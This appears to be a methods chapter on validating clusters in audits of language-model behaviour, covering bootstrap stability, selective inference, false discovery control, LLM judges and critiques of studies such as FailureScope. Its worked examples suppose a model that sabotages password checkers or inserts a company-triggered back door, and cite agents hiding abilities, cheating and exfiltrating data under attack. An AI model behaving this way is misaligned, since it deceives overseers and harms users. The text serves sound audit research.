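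A near-tie could do the same in the password audit. Suppose again that responses of one kind lie at distance 1 from each other and poor programs lie at 1.5 from sound ones, but that half the refusals are curt and half apologetic, with a distance of 1.56 between curt and apologetic ones. With k = 3, k-means would gain almost as much from splitting the programs as from splitting the refusals. In some samples it would separate the poor programs from the sound ones, and in others it would divide the refusals by tone. An auditor interested in three behaviours (sound programs, poor programs and refusals) would find k = 3 unstable, although k = 4 would recover all three.

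### Where stability does find the right number

The proof by Ben-David and colleagues assumes that the software always finds the optimal grouping. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009) examines k-means in practice, where the result depends on the starting centres. If the real groups are well separated and the analyst uses a suitable method to choose the starting centres, each group gets at least one centre. With the right k, the software then reaches the same result every time. With one centre too many, the extra centre can start in any group, so the software splits a different group from run to run. The paper proves that for data from two bell-shaped sources, k-means is stable at k = 2 and unstable at k = 3.

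This explains why stability often works on data with clear groups. It helps less in an audit where behaviours overlap or vary by degree. Chetlapalli and colleagues also kept the best of 50 k-means runs. Keeping the best of many runs brings the software closer to the ideal version in the proof, which makes the original criticism more relevant.

An auditor can partly guard against choosing too few clusters by trying to divide each cluster again. A cluster that splits the same way in every sample may contain two behaviours. However, a cluster of evenly spread values would also split consistently, so an auditor can't use this check to distinguish a real division from an arbitrary one.

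### Why instability still counts against a cluster

These criticisms mostly concern what an auditor may conclude from a high score, but a low score is more informative. Von Luxburg, who co-wrote the 2006 criticism, still holds that analysts should disregard completely unstable groupings. If a cluster appears in only half the bootstrap samples, another auditor of the same model could easily fail to find it, and a reader has no reason to prefer the first audit's list.

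Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) later helped to explain low scores by showing that the amount of data near the cluster boundaries limits how unstable a clustering can be. Unless two groupings fit the data almost equally well, unstable clusters therefore suggest that many responses lie near a boundary, where a small shift can move them into another cluster. They also found that crowded boundaries don't always make a clustering unstable. With the evenly spread values, for example, the boundaries run through crowded regions but stay in place.

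An unstable cluster is weaker evidence of a behaviour, but its instability can't refute a behaviour that the auditor has confirmed in another way. If the auditor runs the 30 programs and they miss most weak passwords, the model has produced 30 poor programs, even if the software never groups them together again. The auditor should then report the behaviour and cite the test, not the cluster, as evidence.

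### Resampling prompts instead of responses

A bootstrap sample should resemble a new audit. Another auditor would probably write new prompts and collect new responses, so resampling individual responses understates how much the result could change.

Suppose an auditor collects 20 responses to each of 15 prompts, and one prompt leads the model to add an odd disclaimer every time. Those 20 responses form a cluster. If the auditor resamples the 300 responses individually, the chance that a sample contains none from that prompt is about one in a billion. The cluster will reappear in almost every sample and appear very stable, even though it depends on a single prompt.

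The auditor should instead draw 15 prompts with replacement and take all the responses to each prompt drawn. The auditor then has to rerun the whole procedure on each sample, including any UMAP step and any rule that selects k. Some samples will contain none of the prompts that produce the cluster. The auditor should score the cluster 0 in those samples, which limits its average Jaccard score.

| Prompts that produce the cluster, out of 15 | Samples with none of them | Highest possible average score |
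|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 4% | 0.96 |

A cluster from one prompt therefore can't reach 0.75. Using hundreds of prompts barely changes this limit, because a bootstrap sample still omits any given prompt about 36% or 37% of the time. A cluster that depends on two prompts can still pass, so the auditor should also report how many prompts contributed to each cluster.

Chetlapalli and colleagues resampled at this level when they drew questions instead of single answers. But all their samples came from the same seven tests, with the questions in their original wording, so the 0.767 does not measure whether other kinds of question or other phrasings would produce the same groups.

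### Leaving out a family of prompts

Random resampling has the same limitation when an auditor writes many variants of a few templates. If ten prompts are versions of one request, nearly every sample will include several of them. To deal with this, the auditor can group the prompts, for example by template, subject or language, and leave out one group at a time.

1. Remove all the responses to one family and cluster the rest.
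2. Match the new clusters to the original ones, using only the responses that remain.
3. Assign the removed responses to the new clusters, and record how many fit none of them well.
4. Repeat for every family.

In the password audit, the auditor might have asked for password checkers in Python, in JavaScript and in a spreadsheet. If the cluster of poor programs disappears when the Python requests are left out, the model may sabotage only Python code. If the cluster reappears whichever kind of request is left out, and the omitted poor programs also fall into it, it is much less likely to be a product of one kind of request.

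To test the effect of wording, the auditor rewrites every prompt without changing its meaning, collects new responses to both versions, and assigns them all to the same clusters. The auditor then compares the mix of clusters for each prompt between the two versions. If the model refuses 30% of the original requests and 32% of the rewritten ones, wording has little effect on how often it refuses. If the figures are 30% and 70%, the refusals may still form one stable cluster, but the auditor can't give a single prevalence for it. Clustering each version separately would also show whether the list of behaviours changes.

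### When the clusters reproduce the prompts

An auditor can calculate the ARI between the clusters and the prompt families. If it is close to 1, the clusters mostly reproduce the prompt families. Such clusters can be very stable, because each new sample contains the same families and divides the same way. But k then measures how many kinds of prompt the auditor wrote, and adding a family would probably add a "behaviour". An auditor who uses only one prompt can't make this comparison, which is one reason the five clusters in *Mapping LLM attractor states* needed testing with a different question.

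One remedy is to cluster the responses to each family separately and check whether similar divisions appear. If the model's replies about passwords, medicines and contracts each divide into refusals and answers, the auditor can report refusal as one behaviour across all three. Another is to subtract each family's average embedding from its responses, which removes much of the similarity that comes from their shared subject. But if the model refuses every question about medicines, refusal is part of that family's average, and subtracting the average hides the refusals.

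A cluster limited to one family of prompts may also be the most important finding in the audit. A model that inserts a back door only when a request names a particular company would produce a cluster that fails both the prompt bootstrap and the test that leaves out a family. The auditor should report the cluster as something the model does when a request names that company. To check this condition, the auditor can write new requests that name the company and matching ones that don't, and compare how often the model inserts a back door.

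## Testing named clusters on responses not used to find them

New requests with and without the company's name would test the back door fairly, because they played no part in finding it. The responses used to form a cluster can't test it fairly. Clustering software groups similar responses, so its clusters differ from each other even if the model doesn't have separate behaviours.

### Splitting one bell curve in half

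Suppose an auditor scores 300 responses for flattery, and the scores follow a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. There are no distinct groups, but k-means with k = 2 still splits the scores near their mean. The upper half averages 0.80 above the mean and the lower half 0.80 below it, a difference of 1.60. Each half has a standard deviation of 0.60, so with 150 responses in each, the standard error of the difference is 0.60 × √(2/150), or 0.07.

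An ordinary t-test would put the halves about 23 standard errors apart, when 2 usually counts as significant. With 1,200 responses the figure would be 46, so more data makes the false finding look more certain. The t-test assumes that the groups were chosen without looking at the scores, but here the responses were split by score, which guaranteed a large difference.

New responses don't always solve this. If the auditor collects 300 more and assigns each to the nearest old cluster, high-scoring responses go to the upper cluster and low-scoring ones to the lower, so the new halves also differ by 1.60. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) show in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* that an ordinary test is still badly misleading after this kind of split.

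Testing on held-out responses helps when the auditor measures something that wasn't used to assign those responses to clusters. In the password audit, the auditor could assign new programs to the "sound" or "poor" cluster by their embeddings, then run them on a list of weak passwords. If the clusters had nothing to do with quality, the programs in each cluster would catch about the same share of the weak passwords. The auditor could also use a permutation test, as *FailureScope* does, to compare the real result with results from shuffled data.

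### Selective inference

Gao and colleagues also offer a way to test clusters on the same data used to form them. Their method, selective inference, accounts for the auditor testing a difference between two clusters only because the software produced them.

1. Measure the distance between the centres of the two clusters.
2. Move the clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their centres, and leave everything else in place.
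3. Find the distances at which the software would still return the same two clusters.
4. Calculate how often chance alone would produce a distance at least as large as the real one, counting only the distances from step 3.

In the bell-curve example, the two halves touch, so on average moving them about 0.008 closer together is enough to push a response into the other half. Clustering then no longer returns the original clusters. The real distance of 1.60 is therefore barely above the smallest distance that counts, and is no longer surprising. The p-value falls below 0.05 in only 5% of such datasets, as it should.

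Gao and colleagues ran both tests on 600 blood cells of a single type, which hierarchical clustering had divided into three clusters. The ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters, and the selective test gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. On a mixture of three cell types, the selective test's p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷, so the selective test can detect clear differences.

The selective test can also miss real differences. When the researchers clustered 107 penguins by bill and flipper length, the difference between two clusters of the same species was significant under the ordinary test (p = 0.004) but not under the selective test (p = 0.59). But the selective test also missed three of the five differences between clusters of different species, although the gaps looked large on a plot.

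The method assumes that responses are independent and normally distributed around their true positions, and that the auditor knows how much they vary. In practice the auditor has to estimate the variation. Overestimating it still controls false findings in large samples but hides more real differences. An audit with 20 responses to each prompt would violate independence, and embeddings may not be normally distributed.

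*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) adapts the test to k-means. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) tests one measurement at a time, which would help an auditor learn how two clusters differ, but it also assumes bell-shaped variation. A small p-value from any of these tests is evidence that the clusters' true averages differ. It doesn't show a gap between the clusters, because splitting a smooth scale of flattery into upper and lower halves also produces groups with different averages.

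### Every cluster adds a hypothesis

Each named cluster is a claim that the auditor can test, so reporting more clusters means more tests and more chances of a false finding. If every claim is false and each independent test has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 23% with five tests, 64% with 20, and 92% with 50.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. It limits the chance of even one false finding, but it can make auditors miss many real ones. Auditors who can tolerate a few errors can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those they report. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the usual method in 1995. The auditor sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at position i with a limit of (i/M) × 0.05. The auditor then reports every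 finding up to and including the last one whose p-value is within its limit.

Suppose an audit has five clusters with the p-values below. In a second version, the auditor raises k and adds five more clusters, all with p-values above 0.2.

| Position | p-value | Limit with 5 clusters | Limit with 10 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
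| 4 | 0.035 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The auditor reports four findings with five clusters but only one with ten, although the evidence for the other three has not changed. Using the Bonferroni correction, the auditor would report one finding in both cases.

The number of tests includes those the auditor leaves out of the report. An auditor who tests groupings with 5, 8 and 12 clusters on the same held-out responses has tested 25 hypotheses, even if the report mentions only the best grouping. Choosing k before opening the held-out set avoids the extra tests.

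### Turning clusters into predictions about two models

Kempf and colleagues built held-out testing into a method for finding how two language models differ.

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 WildChat prompts.
2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
3. The software replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" can share a cluster. It embeds the differences, reduces the embeddings to 30 dimensions, ending with UMAP, and groups them with HDBSCAN.
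4. Gemini turns each cluster into one hypothesis. The hypothesis names the model to which most differences in the cluster referred, and the software drops the cluster if that majority is below 65%.
5. Gemini then acts as judge. It reads the hypothesis, a prompt and both answers, and decides which answer fits the hypothesis better, or neither. It doesn't know which model wrote which answer, and the software shuffles their order.

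The researchers use the judge twice. On the original prompts, it removes hypotheses that the data don't support. On 500 held-out prompts, it provides two scores:

frequency = prompts where the judge picks either model / 500

accuracy = prompts where the judge picks the predicted model / prompts where it picks either

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. Frequency counts the prompts where the judge finds a difference between the two models' responses, so it is not the same as prevalence. If both models refused the same 90 requests in the same way, a hypothesis about refusals could have a frequency of zero.

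Kempf and colleagues separated the two scores because an earlier measure that combined them could give very different behaviours the same result. A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model gets a combined score of 0.1, and so does one that appears every time but identifies the right model 55% of the time.

The method was tried on three pairs of models. Two pairs each consisted of an ordinary model and a version of it trained to have a known behaviour, and the third consisted of two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

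| Changed model | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on risky financial advice | gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| | gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| | invents or misstates facts | 71.3% | 39.1% |
| Gemini preview release | uses tables | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| | uses headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |
| Gemma, trained to assume the user is a woman | gives much shorter answers | 97.3% | 83.0% |
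| | confidently invents facts | 72.0% | 26.5% |

The harmful-advice result comes from 17 of the 500 prompts, and the judge picked the right model on all 17. A judge guessing at random would do that about once in 131,000 tries, so the difference is almost certainly real. Seventeen cases are too few to show that the accuracy is exactly 100%, though, because a judge with a true accuracy of 84% would still get all 17 right about one time in twenty.

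The number of hypotheses also matters most for rare behaviours. With 17 cases, the judge would have to be right 13 times for a significant result if there were one hypothesis, and 15 times if there were 20 and Bonferroni's correction were applied. Kempf and colleagues report accuracy and frequency but don't test each hypothesis for significance. This matters little for the harmful advice but more for the Gemini releases, where the average accuracy was only 63.4%.

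The wording of a hypothesis affects its frequency too. Kempf and colleagues compared their clusters with a method based on sparse autoencoders, which produced a description of the same Qwen model as giving advice that is "counter-intuitive, potentially harmful, or goes against common best practices". This description was broader than the one from clustering, and its frequency was five times as high, at 17.2%, with an accuracy of 96.5%. The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall, but clustering usually produced more general descriptions. For example, clustering produced the description "uses tables" for the Gemini preview, while the other method produced one about greater use of the characters that draw tables.

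The researchers checked the claim about tables by searching the answers for table formatting instead of using a judge. The share of answers with a table rose from 0.7% in the stable release to 13.9% in the preview. This increase of about 13 percentage points is close to the 11.4% frequency. They also measured the length of the Qwen models' answers, which averaged 496 tokens before the extra training and 68 after. These checks are stronger evidence than the judge's scores because they don't depend on a language model's reading of the text.

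### The planted behaviour that nobody found

Neither method found that the altered Gemma model assumed its user was a woman. Both reported side effects of the training instead, such as shorter answers and repetition, and those hypotheses did well on the held-out prompts. Held-out tests check the clusters in a report but can't reveal which ones are missing.

Kempf and colleagues then looked for the cause. The altered model did make the assumption when asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding, so the training had worked. But a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to elicit it. When the researchers collected 200 answers to each of those prompts from both models, the judges found the assumption in fewer than 7% of either model's answers. The altered model's original 1,000 answers may therefore have contained at most about four examples. The ordinary model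 made the assumption about as often, so there was hardly any difference to find at any value of k.

Researchers recognised this failure only because they knew what to look for. They can measure what a method misses by using planted behaviours, like the invented conversations that Clio's developers used. An auditor of an unfamiliar model could plant a few behaviours in a copy of it to get some idea of how rare a behaviour must be for the audit to miss it.

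### One hypothesis for each group of prompts

Another approach clusters the prompts instead of the responses. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after a change. Because both versions answer the same prompts, a difference between their answers can't come only from the prompts' subject matter.

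1. **Group the prompts.** One collection, Persona, already has 135 categories of statements about traits and opinions. For the other two, the software embeds the prompts and applies k-means, with k = 50 for BOLD, a set of unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, and k = 15 for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.
2. **Divide each group.** Some prompts are for forming a hypothesis and the rest for testing it. All answers to one prompt stay on the same side.
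3. **Write one hypothesis per group.** GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each version and describes how they differ.
4. **Test it.** A cheaper model reads the hypothesis and one held-out answer at a time, and gives a score from 0 to 100 for which version wrote it.
5. **Control false discoveries.** The software calculates a p-value for each hypothesis and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg method to each collection at 5%.

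The researchers choose the number of groups, k, according to the size of the collection and the detail they want. This number determines how many hypotheses the audit tests, so it isn't an estimate of how many behaviours there are. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Persona (135 tested) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
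| trained on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| ten facts edited | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| trained to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The zero suggests that the method seldom reports spurious differences when there are few or no real ones. But on BOLD, the same model showed side effects that an auditor using only Persona would have missed. It more often left sentences unfinished or completed them vaguely.

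### More groups or more tests per group

The p-values come from the AUC, the chance that a random answer from one version scores higher than a random answer from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means that the hypothesis doesn't help to tell them apart. With N scored answers per hypothesis, Pope and colleagues estimate that the lowest significant AUC is about

0.5 + z / √(3N)

where z rises as the test becomes stricter. For 135 hypotheses with 120 answers each, Bonferroni's correction gives a minimum of 0.68. If the auditor spent the same 16,200 judgements on 15 hypotheses, the minimum would fall to 0.55.

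The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows higher p-values as more hypotheses pass. When 108 of 135 pass, the limit is (108/135) × 0.05, or 0.04, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.59. The weakest Persona hypothesis that passed for the reasoning-trained model had an average AUC of 0.593, very close to that value.

Using fewer groups makes weak, widespread effects easier to detect, but it can hide an effect that occurs with only a few prompts. After the ten edits, for example, one model often described entertainers as political figures with links to the Soviet Union or Albania. The hypothesis describing this behaviour had an AUC of 0.877 in the group of prompts where it arose but only 0.555 in other groups.

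Different groups also lead to overlapping hypotheses. About 146 hypotheses passed for the reasoning-trained model, and one run's summary organised them into 19 themes. Pope and colleagues also cluster the hypotheses by how similar their scores are on the same answers, and pick one from each cluster as an example. They use the silhouette to choose a number of clusters from three to eight, the most they would ask anyone to read. They tested the hypotheses, but not the themes, on held-out answers, so those tests do not statistically confirm all 19 themes.

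### A hypothesis can pass with the wrong description

Pope and colleagues also planted 36 traits, one at a time, by instructing a model to answer as someone who was, for example, religious or interested in power. They then looked for each trait using prompts about the other 35. Nearly every hypothesis passed, and in every run at least one named the planted trait. But on average only 65% of the groups produced a hypothesis that named it, and only 10% did when the trait was opposition to LGBTQ rights.

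The hypotheses that failed to name the trait had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that named it. They usually described something related but less specific. Passing a held-out test therefore shows that a description helps to identify the model, but not that every part of it is true. Pope and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the test favours long descriptions that combine several differences. An auditor who needs to know which part is right can test each one separately, though this adds a hypothesis for every extra part.

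### When the judge is wrong

All these scores depend on a language model's judgement. Kempf and colleagues gave their judge two travel-guide passages that advised modest clothing, "especially for women". It labelled only one of them as assuming a female reader. Two versions of Gemini also gave different results for which Gemma model made this assumption more often on English prompts.

Changing the judge can change the number of findings. Pope and colleagues reran their pipeline with two other judges and averaged the number of passing hypotheses over the three collections.

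| Change to the model | Qwen3-Next | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained on another model's reasoning | 52.7 | 53.3 | 44.7 |
| ten facts edited | 29.3 | 14.0 | 16.7 |
| trained to forget Harry Potter | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Training on another model's reasoning had the largest effect under all three judges, but the count for the edited facts depends heavily on the judge. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the questions are vague. When two of the researchers decided whether each of 60 hypotheses named the planted trait, they agreed with each other 77% of the time. One matched the language model that made the same decisions 83% of the time, and the other matched it 77% of the time.

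A judge's random mistakes mostly make real differences harder to confirm, but consistent mistakes are more dangerous because they can lead it to confirm a false description. For example, the altered Qwen model gave much shorter answers, so a judge that mistook brevity for carelessness would pick it as the model that "gives careless answers" and confirm that hypothesis, even if the answers were careful. Kempf and colleagues used the same version of Gemini to list differences, name clusters and judge the results, so one misunderstanding could affect all three steps. Pope and colleagues used different models to write and test hypotheses, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because different models can share a bias.

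### Checking the judge against the transcripts

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) compared AI auditors with human reviewers on logs of agents doing software and research tasks. When the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of harmless logs, the best ones caught nearly all the cheating and about 80% of the cases where an agent hid its abilities. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but not for finding almost every case of it.

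Even an estimate of prevalence needs correction. Suppose a judge in the password audit catches 80% of poor programs and wrongly flags 5% of other responses. It would flag 24 of the 30 poor programs and about 14 of the other 270 responses, so the apparent prevalence would be about 12.5% instead of 10%. If the auditor knows both error rates, the correction is

true prevalence = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of real cases caught − false alarm rate)

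which gives (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 10%. For a back door in 1% of responses, the same judge would report nearly 6%, and only about one flag in seven would be right. The correction still works on average, but a small mistake in the assumed false alarm rate would then matter more than the behaviour itself.

The auditor can estimate both rates by reading transcripts, but an AI reader may repeat the audited model's account of what it did. According to Hall and Thompson, the evaluation organisation METR had this problem when it used AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts from a hack by other agents. One of its AI readers, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. A judge could similarly accept a poor password program because the model presents it as finished.

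Reading only the flagged responses reveals false alarms but not missed cases. In the example, the judge leaves 262 responses unflagged, six of which are poor programs. An auditor who checked 50 of these 262 responses at random would have a 28% chance of finding none of the six. Starting with the responses the judge was least certain about would probably find more of them, but the auditor could no longer use that sample to estimate how many the judge had missed.

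## How the audit's findings change with the number

Even if the judge made no mistakes, an audit's figures would depend on k, the number of clusters. The 300 responses in the password audit consist of 180 sound programs, 30 poor ones and 90 refusals. Suppose the software recovers these groups perfectly at k = 3, and at k = 5 also divides the sound programs into three styles of 60 each, such as short scripts, heavily commented programs and programs with a menu.

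| | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound programs | 70%, mixed with poor ones | 60% | 20%, 20%, 20% |
| Poor programs | hidden | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Largest cluster | programs | sound programs | refusals |
| Entropy | 0.61 nats | 0.90 nats | 1.56 nats |

All three columns describe the same 300 responses. The poor programs don't show up with two clusters but appear at 10% with three. With five, refusal becomes the "most common behaviour", only because the software has split compliance into smaller clusters. Entropy, the measure of variety used earlier (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms), more than doubles between k = 2 and k = 5, which could be mistaken for evidence of a less predictable model.

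### Claims that depend on k and claims that don't

Of the audit's findings, whether a behaviour exists depends least on k, the number of clusters. A direct test can confirm that the programs are poor however the software groups them, so k affects only whether the auditor notices them. The auditor may miss a behaviour if k is so small that the behaviour is merged into a larger cluster, or so large that it is split among clusters too small to attract attention.

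A cluster's prevalence changes only when its boundary moves. Refusals stay at 30% in all three columns, but a different clustering could have split them into curt and apologetic refusals at 15% each. An auditor can avoid this problem by defining the behaviour in words, or with a test, and counting it across all responses, regardless of cluster.

Rankings are more fragile because they depend on every cluster boundary. For example, to call refusal the most common behaviour is to compare a broad category with narrow ones such as "heavily commented programs". K-means can make this worse, since an extra cluster usually reduces the squared distance most when it splits a large or varied group. As k increases, common but varied behaviours therefore tend to fall in the ranking and uniform ones tend to rise.

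Measures of diversity always rise when a cluster splits. Entropy rises by the cluster's share times the entropy of the split, so splitting the sound programs into three equal styles adds 0.6 × ln 3, or 0.66. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, ln k, gives a value that still depends on the number of clusters, k. It is 0.88 for 2 clusters, 0.82 for 3 and 0.97 for 5.

The choice of k can reverse the result of a comparison between two models, even when the same clusters are used for both. Suppose model A is the one above, and model B writes sound programs in 55% of cases, all in one style, writes poor ones in 5%, and refuses in 40%.

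| | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of A | 0.61 | 0.90 | 1.56 |
| Entropy of B | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Difference in refusals | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Share of B's responses that would have to change cluster to match A | 10% | 10% | 45% |

B looks more varied than A with two clusters and less varied with three or five. The difference in refusals stays at 10 points because refusals always have their own cluster. The values in the last row grow because finer clusters show that B writes in only one style, a kind of difference that merging clusters can hide but can't create.

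Finer clusters also produce larger differences by chance. Two samples of 300 responses from the same model would typically differ by about 3% on this measure with k = 2, 6% with k = 5, and 23% with 50 clusters of equal size. An auditor who uses many clusters to compare models therefore needs to know how large a difference to expect by chance at that k.

Freyaldenhoven repeated an analysis of American metropolitan areas with seven different numbers of clusters, from 2 to 10. At every number, grouping areas by text separated their employment patterns better than chance, and a text method scored highest. The best text method changed with the number of clusters, so the analysis supports using text but doesn't show which text method to use.

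Individual clusters can also differ in how much they depend on k, the number of clusters. *Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis* (2026) grouped embeddings of 58 studies with k-means. One cluster stayed essentially the same when k was three, four or five, while k-means subdivided the rest. A claim about that cluster would need less qualification than one about the others.

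### How FailureScope reached 25 clusters

*FailureScope*, by Nicholas Saban, includes enough detail for readers to check how Saban arrived at the number of clusters. He collected 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following, and recorded which of 18 models passed each task.

1. Keep the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models failed.
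2. Describe each task by 18 pass/fail results, one per model. About 55% of the results were missing, largely because twelve models had none for three of the benchmarks. Fill each gap with that model's average.
3. Add an embedding of the task's text, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for the pass/fail record.
4. Reduce the data to 30 dimensions with UMAP and group the tasks with HDBSCAN, using a minimum cluster size of 10.
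5. Try to split any cluster of more than 200 tasks again, then have a language model, GPT-5.4, name each cluster from five typical tasks.

The main result is 25 clusters. Other results in the same paper give quite different numbers.

| Version | Clusters | Silhouette | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| main result | 25 | 0.119 | 3.0% |
| rerun for a permutation test | 23 | 0.140 | 2.4% |
| no weight on the text | 16 | 0.21 | 20.3% |
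| weight of 0.3 on the text | 14 | 0.28 | 23.7% |
| gaps filled with 0.5 | 14 | 0.680 | 1.0% |
| gaps filled with failures | 10 | 0.774 | 0.9% |
| gaps filled with the task's own average | 10 | 0.775 | 0.9% |
| first stage only, minimum size from 5 to 30 | 7 to 10 | 0.073 to 0.095 | 0% to 1.9% |

It is unclear how the last row leads to the first. With a minimum size of 10, the first stage gives nine clusters. The only later split Saban describes divides a cluster of 278 tasks in two, which would make ten clusters instead of 25. The first-stage figures may come from a different dimension-reduction method, since the paper's pseudocode uses PCA where the main text uses UMAP. Saban doesn't explain the difference.

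Some figures may also come from different versions of the clusters. Saban reports that 86.7% of the 25 clusters contain tasks from more than one benchmark, but no whole number of clusters out of 25 gives that percentage. It matches 13 out of 15, and an earlier version had 15 clusters.

Saban reports choosing the text weight and the minimum size by silhouette. However, a text weight of 0.3 scores much higher than the chosen 0.1, and minimum sizes of 15 and above score slightly higher than the chosen 10. A text weight of 0.1 may still be the better choice because it leaves 3% of tasks as noise, compared with 24% at 0.3, but that is a different reason from the silhouette score.

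The method of filling gaps has the largest effect. Filling them with failures cuts the number of clusters from 25 to 10 and raises the silhouette score from 0.119 to 0.774. The higher score doesn't show that ten is the right number, because much of it probably comes from tasks with identical records, which form tight clusters. All four leading models failed 836 of the 1,253 tasks. When every known result for a task is a failure, the task's average is zero, so filling its gaps with that average is the same as filling them with failures. Both methods therefore give many tasks identical records, and both produce ten clusters.

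The failures also look doubtful. Of those 836 tasks, 809 come from two benchmarks, MMLU and MBPP (a set of basic Python exercises). The counts imply that all four leading models failed 91% of the MBPP exercises and 71% of the MMLU questions. Models of this strength normally pass most of both, so a scoring error seems likely. If so, some clusters could reflect that error, which no choice of k would correct.

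### Evidence that doesn't test the count

*FailureScope* reports that the clusters agreed almost perfectly when Saban resampled the tasks 50 times, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.99. But Saban kept the embedding fixed, so the filled gaps, the text weight and the set of models never changed. The result is good evidence that the clusters don't depend on a few particular tasks, but it doesn't measure the effect of the choices in the table, which are what change the count.

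Rerunning the procedure gave 23 clusters instead of 25. Saban attributes this to HDBSCAN's seeding, despite reporting a fixed seed for every random step. A difference in software versions could be the cause. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of web pages that people made with AI coding tools, warns that its exact clusters can vary between library versions even with the same seed.

Saban also used a second language model to check the names of the earlier 15 clusters. Its answer for the type of failure matched GPT-5.4's in 11 of the 15. It classified 54.7% of sampled tasks as fitting their cluster's name. The figure was 93% in the arithmetic clusters but only 30% in the parts of the largest cluster. The arithmetic clusters therefore seem easy to recognise, while the largest one mixes different kinds of task.

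The clusters did help with choosing tasks to test a model that wasn't used to form them. Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters from the other 17, and used tasks spread over the clusters to estimate where the omitted model was weakest. Kendall's τ compares the estimated order of the clusters, from the model's weakest to its strongest, with the order based on all the tasks. It is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

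| Tasks chosen | Spread over clusters | Spread over benchmarks | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Choosing tasks by cluster has a clear advantage at 50 tasks, but at 25 tasks it is barely better than random choice, and from 100 upwards spreading tasks over benchmarks works slightly better. The comparison also favours the clusters, because they define the order that every method has to recover. Saban didn't repeat it with other numbers of clusters, so 10 or 40 might have worked just as well. It is also unclear whether this test used 25 clusters. The method is supposed to choose at least three tasks from each cluster, so 25 clusters would need at least 75 tasks, and 50 tasks allow at most 16 clusters.

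In a second test, Saban predicted whether the omitted model would fail at least half the tasks in a cluster. Predictions based on the most similar model had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models. This is good evidence that similar models tend to fail the same kinds of task, though it doesn't show how many kinds there are.

### Why fixed labels make a permutation test too easy

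Saban defends the low silhouette with a permutation test on the version with 23 clusters. The test kept every task's cluster label and shuffled each model's results among the tasks. This preserved each model's overall pass rate but removed the models' tendency to fail the same tasks. Saban recalculated the silhouette with the original labels after each of 1,000 shuffles. The real score was 0.140. The shuffled scores averaged −0.085, and none reached 0.140.

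The shuffled data had almost no chance of scoring well, because the software reused the labels it had fitted to the real data instead of fitting new ones. Suppose an auditor has 300 flattery scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, with no groups. Splitting them into two equal clusters gives a silhouette of about 0.63, and splitting them into ten gives about 0.54. If the auditor shuffles the scores but keeps the labels, every cluster contains scores from the whole range, and the silhouette falls to about zero or below. Two clusters and ten clusters would both pass the test easily, although neither number is right.

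A fairer test would cluster each shuffled dataset from scratch, as Contreras did with the khipus. Saban decided that 1,000 extra runs of UMAP and HDBSCAN would take too much computation, but 99 would have been enough to reach a p-value of 0.01.

Even the fairer test would need better artificial data. Shuffling removes all correlation between the models' results, but some correlation is inevitable because some tasks are harder than others. *Entia Non Sunt Multiplicanda*, a simulation study of clustering in psychology, found a substantial risk of detecting nonexistent clusters when measurements are even modestly correlated (about 0.2). The artificial tasks should therefore vary smoothly from easy to hard, so that the test can check for groups beyond those that difficulty alone could produce.

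### A finding that needs no clusters

The most useful finding in *FailureScope* for a safety auditor doesn't depend on the number of clusters. Saban examined 630 logs of agents that had received instructions to send data out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. In one family of attacks, a language model judge labelled 73% to 100% of cases as successful, depending on the model under attack, but the sandbox recorded no network commands. The agents had described the malicious script without running it, and the judge had counted these descriptions as successful attacks.

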